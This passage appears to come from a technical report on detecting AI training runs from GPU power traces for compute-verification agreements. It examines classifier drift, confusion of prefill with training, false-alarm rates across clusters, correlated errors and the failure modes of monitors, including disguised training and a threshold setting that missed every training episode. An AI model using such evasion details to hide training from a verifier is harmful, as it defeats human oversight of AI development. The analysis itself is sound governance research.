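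Karimi and colleagues used an open-set classifier, which first checks whether a job resembles any known class and, unlike an ordinary random forest, can label it "unknown". When unknown jobs become numerous or important enough, the operators repeat the clustering and add new classes. This handles drift better than a fixed list of classes, but somebody has to keep reviewing the new groups.

The classes describe the shape of a power curve, for example steady and compute-intensive. They don't identify the program or its purpose, so a training run and a physics simulation could belong to the same class. Ten-second averaging also reduces the amplitude of a rhythm near 1 Hz to at most about 3% of its original value, so the method could not use the rhythm of a large training run to tell the two apart.

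*Minos* shows how easily such groups can mix different kinds of work. It uses 18 benchmark workloads on two research clusters instead of production logs. Its power classes describe how often and how far a program exceeds the GPU's rated power. Llama inference and the physics code LSMS have very different power traces, but both belong to the "high-spike" class because their highest peaks are similar. Training and inference with Llama 2 can also share a class.

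The same program can also change class. The image generator Stable Diffusion moved from "mixed" to "high-spike" when its batch size rose from 32 to 64. Two versions of PageRank, a program that ranks the nodes of a network, fell into different classes of GPU use on the same data, because one was limited by computation and the other by memory. An ordinary software update or heavier demand could therefore change a program's label without changing its purpose.

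### Moving to another GPU

A data centre may contain several generations of GPU, and its operator will eventually buy one that didn't exist when the classifier was fitted. Classifiers that Rahman and Tajdari fitted on a single consumer card often scored below 50% on data-centre GPUs. They did much better when they fitted a classifier on eight GPU types and tested it on the ninth:

| GPU under test | Accuracy after fitting on the same type | Accuracy after fitting on the other eight types |
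|---|---|---|
| RTX 4050 laptop | 95.1% | 100% |
| RTX 5090 | 97.6% | 100% |
| RTX 5080 | 99.9% | 100% |
| A100, both versions | 100% | 100% |
| H100, both versions | 99.4 to 99.5% | 100% |
| H200 | 99.7% | 100% |
| B200 | 99.6% | 99.8% |

Classifiers trained on a single consumer card probably fail because of the difference in scale. The laptop card has 6 gigabytes of memory, while the H200 has 141. A decision tree fitted on the laptop might contain a rule that a job using more than 4 gigabytes is probably training, but almost any language model on an H200 uses more than that. Including examples from several GPU types in the training data makes such rules less likely.

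The other eight GPU types were a better source of examples than the GPU under test, probably because they supplied more runs and a wider range of programs. Rahman and Tajdari ran many of their programs on several GPU types, so a program run on the ninth GPU had often appeared in the fitting data from another type. The test therefore combines new hardware with mostly familiar programs, whereas a new data centre would often have both unfamiliar hardware and unfamiliar programs.

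Most of the data-centre GPUs were also closely related to at least one of the other eight types. When the researchers left out one version of the A100 or H100, the other version was still included, and the H200 has the same architecture as the H100. The B200 was the only data-centre GPU of its generation and the only one that scored below 100%, by a small margin. All nine types came from NVIDIA, so the test doesn't cover AMD's GPUs or Google's AI chips.

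It is still unknown whether a classifier that uses a fast probe on the supply cable carries over from one device to another. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded a single H200 and have not tested their classifier on a second one.

### Moving to another day

A signal can also change when the hardware and program stay the same. Kimpson recorded an H200 generating tokens with the same model on four days within a five-day period. To test a reference from a single session, he took ten windows from about four minutes of one recording and checked which other windows looked unusual by comparison. He repeated this for three recordings from different days. On average, 29% of the windows from other days looked unusual.

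The change of day did not cause all of this error, since the same reference also flagged 11% of the remaining windows from its own recording. Ten windows were probably too few to cover the normal variation in even one session. The other 18 percentage points are a better estimate of the effect of changing days, though three recordings are too few for a precise figure.

A reference that covered several sessions flagged only 0.6% of the token-generation windows on a separate test day. The two figures are not directly comparable, because this reference was much longer and used a different rule for flagging. Across all five recordings of token generation, it flagged only the first window of each recording, or five of 850 windows. This fits the result from MIT, where the beginning of a job was also the hardest part to classify.

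Idle GPUs were less consistent. The longer reference flagged 0.1% of idle windows on the test day but 9% on the following day. An idle GPU draws little current, so small disturbances make up more of the signal. Kimpson's recorder also had no filter against frequencies too high for its sampling rate. In the worst case, interference from those frequencies could be 13 times as strong as the idle signal, and idle features would then mostly describe the interference.

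Five days is also short for a verification agreement that might last years. The experiment used one small model and one GPU, and it doesn't show what happens after a driver update, a change of model or a hot summer. A verifier would probably have to renew the reference from time to time with new recordings of permitted work.

### Harmless work that resembles training

Classifiers often confuse prefill with training because, like training's forward pass, it keeps the arithmetic units busy. Kimpson tested two versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier on 170 prefill windows. The version fitted only to ordinary recordings flagged 2.4% of them as training, while the version also fitted to examples of disguised training flagged all 170.

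Adding training examples that resembled inference probably moved the boundary between the two classes, leaving Kimpson's prefill windows on the wrong side. The change also let the second version recognise training that shared the GPU equally with inference, which the first had missed. A verifier could not have predicted these errors from either version's accuracy on its own data.

The similarity between training and other workloads doesn't depend on one classifier. Rahman and Tajdari measured arithmetic intensity, the number of calculations a program performs for each byte it fetches from memory. On an H100, 101 of the 286 non-training configurations they tested (35%) fell within the range typical of training. Prefill with 32-bit numbers matched training almost exactly, and image classification entered the range when the batches were large enough. They chose these configurations as difficult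 cases, so 35% is not an estimate for a real data centre. But the overlap shows that arithmetic intensity alone can't separate training from inference, which is why their classifier also uses changes over time.

Changes over time can mislead too. Kimpson and colleagues simulated the power of five loads that repeat a cycle without training a model. They tested three classifiers that combined several measures of rhythm or waveform, each set to flag 1% of ordinary simulated inference:

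| Simulated load | Share scored as training |
|---|---|
| Training steps whose weight updates the program discards | 100% |
| Gradient calculations with no weight update | 97 to 100% |
| Non-AI program with a training-like cycle | 100% |
| Power controller switching at 0.4 Hz | 100% |
| Inference with requests that rise and fall at 0.9 Hz | 100% |

The researchers deliberately gave these loads a regular cycle, and the first is identical to training in their simulation, so its 100% was inevitable. The table shows what would happen if such loads were present, but not how common they are. Some are plausible, though. A company might run a large batch of test questions overnight, or reserve a group of servers for reading prompts and keep them constantly busy, and both could repeat similar forward passes at regular intervals.

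When two kinds of work produce the same range of power traces, any classifier that uses only those traces must flag both equally often. To tell them apart, the verifier would need other information, such as network traffic or a record of the jobs.

A GPU's own hardware can also produce a rhythm. On a single A100, Kimpson and colleagues found one between 0.31 and 0.45 Hz that came from the card's power management. It appeared when the workload varied and disappeared when the GPU was idle or under constant load. Its frequency falls within the band that their facility tracker searches.

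The effect should matter less in a large cluster, because the rhythms of independent controllers partly cancel out, while those of a synchronised training run do not. Kimpson and colleagues also suggest keeping a list of known hardware rhythms for each site, as physicists do when searching for gravitational waves. Compiling the list requires access to the site's hardware, and a training run whose rhythm happened to match one on the list could go unnoticed.

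### How many false flags a cluster would produce

Even a small error rate produces many false flags when a verifier checks thousands of GPUs all day. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier takes a new window every 15 seconds and wrongly flags 3.06% of the windows without training. For 10,000 GPUs that do no training:

- Each GPU produces 86,400 ÷ 15 = 5,760 windows a day.
- All the GPUs together produce 57.6 million windows.
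- The classifier wrongly flags 57.6 million × 3.06%, or about 1.8 million of them.

That is about 176 false flags per GPU each day, or one every eight minutes. If some of the GPUs are training, the share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how many:

| GPUs training, out of 10,000 | Correct flags a day | False flags a day | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 57,000 | 1.76 million | 3% |
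| 100 | 570,000 | 1.74 million | 25% |
| 5,000 | 28.5 million | 0.88 million | 97% |

The last row resembles the researchers' test data, in which a little over half of the windows contained training. The first row is closer to what a verifier would face when looking for a small forbidden job in a large cluster. For half of the flags to be correct in that case, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%.

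The 3.06% may not apply to a real cluster. It comes from a data set that includes many disguised training runs, which make the classes harder to separate. With ordinary work only, and with every GPU type represented in the fitting data, Rahman and Tajdari report no errors on new runs. But their data lack some common kinds of production work, including inference for many simultaneous users and the processing of large databases.

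A perfect score on a few hundred runs also does not rule out a substantial error rate. Suppose the classifier had correctly classified all 537 of their non-training runs. A classifier with a true error rate of 0.56% per run would still do that about 5% of the time, if the runs were independent. On a cluster like MIT's, with more than a million jobs in six months, that error rate would mean more than 5,600 jobs wrongly flagged as training.

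### Requiring several flags

The usual reply to this arithmetic is that a verifier doesn't have to act on a single window, because a training run lasts for many windows while a random error should affect only a few. Kimpson's monitor starts an alarm when at least three of five consecutive windows are flagged, and ends it after five unflagged windows in a row.

If the errors in different windows were independent, this rule would help a great deal. With a false-alarm rate of *p* per window, the chance that at least three of five windows are wrong is:

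10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

For *p* = 3.06%, the result is about 0.027%, or one in 3,700. The rule would be met about 16,000 times across the 57.6 million windows a day, instead of 1.8 million times. It would miss almost no training, because a classifier that catches 98.9% of training windows will nearly always catch at least three out of five.

In Kimpson's test, the monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. Most of that time was easy, since the GPU was idle for 8.35 hours and generated tokens for only 28.5 minutes. The alarm came while the GPU was idle. There were no alarms during token generation, but that period was so short that the true alarm rate during generation could still be as high as 6.3 an hour. The test day included no prefill.

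If each GPU raised one alarm per 8.8 hours, 10,000 GPUs would produce about 27,000 alarms a day. This estimate is very uncertain because it is based on a single alarm, and its 95% range runs from about 700 to 150,000 alarms a day. Even 700 a day would be a lot of work for a team of inspectors if each alarm needed a separate visit.

### Why errors occur together

The calculation for three out of five windows assumes that each window provides new evidence. Kimpson's five-second windows start only one second apart, so five consecutive windows cover nine seconds and all include the middle second. A brief disturbance in that second could affect all five windows and trigger the alarm. Rahman and Tajdari's 30-second windows start 15 seconds apart, so neighbouring windows share half their data.

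Spacing the windows further apart would reduce this overlap, but a harmless program that resembles training may resemble it for as long as it runs. The classifier that flagged all of Kimpson's prefill windows would satisfy any voting rule, whether the rule required three windows out of five or 300 out of 500.

Rahman and Tajdari's results suggest that many of their errors are of this lasting kind. Their accuracy stayed between 98.2 and 99.0% as they lengthened the window from 15 seconds to two minutes. If most errors came from random fluctuations, a two-minute window should have averaged many of them out. It seems more likely that some programs are hard to classify however long the classifier observes them.

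The same problem affects the day-long test that Kimpson and colleagues designed for a facility meter. The test scores the evidence from each five-minute trace as 1 ÷ (2√*p*), where *p* is roughly the share of permitted traces that score at least as high. It multiplies these values together over successive traces until the product exceeds 1,000.

The test works like a series of fair bets. If the facility does only permitted work, *p* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the average evidence is:

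∫₀¹ 1 ÷ (2√*p*) d*p* = 1

The false-alarm probability stays at or below 0.1% however long the verifier watches, just as a gambler who starts with one dollar and makes only fair bets has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of ever reaching 1,000 dollars. The three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days are consistent with that limit.

However, a verifier would probably have to restart the test regularly, because the product would be around 10⁻²⁴ after a typical day of permitted work. If training began the next day, even traces with the strongest possible evidence would take about an hour and a half to raise an alarm, compared with ten minutes after a restart. Each restart also adds a new chance of a false alarm.

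The bets are fair only if a high score in one trace doesn't make a high score in the next more likely. Suppose that a site starts a harmless job that was not in the reference data, and that all its traces score in the same upper part of the permitted range:

| Value of *p* for every trace | Evidence per trace | Time until the false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5.0 | 25 minutes |
| 0.05 | 2.2 | 45 minutes |
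| 0.10 | 1.6 | 1 hour 20 minutes |
| 0.20 | 1.1 | 5 hours 10 minutes |
| 0.30 | 0.9 | Never |

If traces were independent, the chance of five consecutive values of 0.01 or lower would be one in ten billion, but a persistent job is certain to produce them. Even a job that scores only moderately high can trigger the alarm within a working day, because the test counts every trace as independent evidence. Kimpson and colleagues therefore recommend calibrating the test on the site's own traces.

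Correlated errors can make a verifier's work easier, because a single explanation can settle all 1,000 alarms caused by a harmless job on 1,000 GPUs. The number of unfamiliar jobs may then matter more than the number of flagged windows. The verifier could group the alarms by job, investigate each new job once and add it to the reference, much as Karimi and colleagues add new classes on Summit. This requires a reliable record of which GPUs belong to which job, which usually comes from the operator.

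Raising the threshold until the alarms stop, though easier, can disable the monitor. Kimpson fitted one version of his monitor only to token generation, then set its threshold with recordings that also included an idle GPU. This version scored idling as unusual, which raised its threshold to 0.786, compared with 0.629 for the monitor fitted to all the permitted work. It raised no false alarms on the test day but missed all 188 training episodes. A verifier could discover such a failure by running known training on the GPU, since this version flagged only 0.17% of ordinary training windows.
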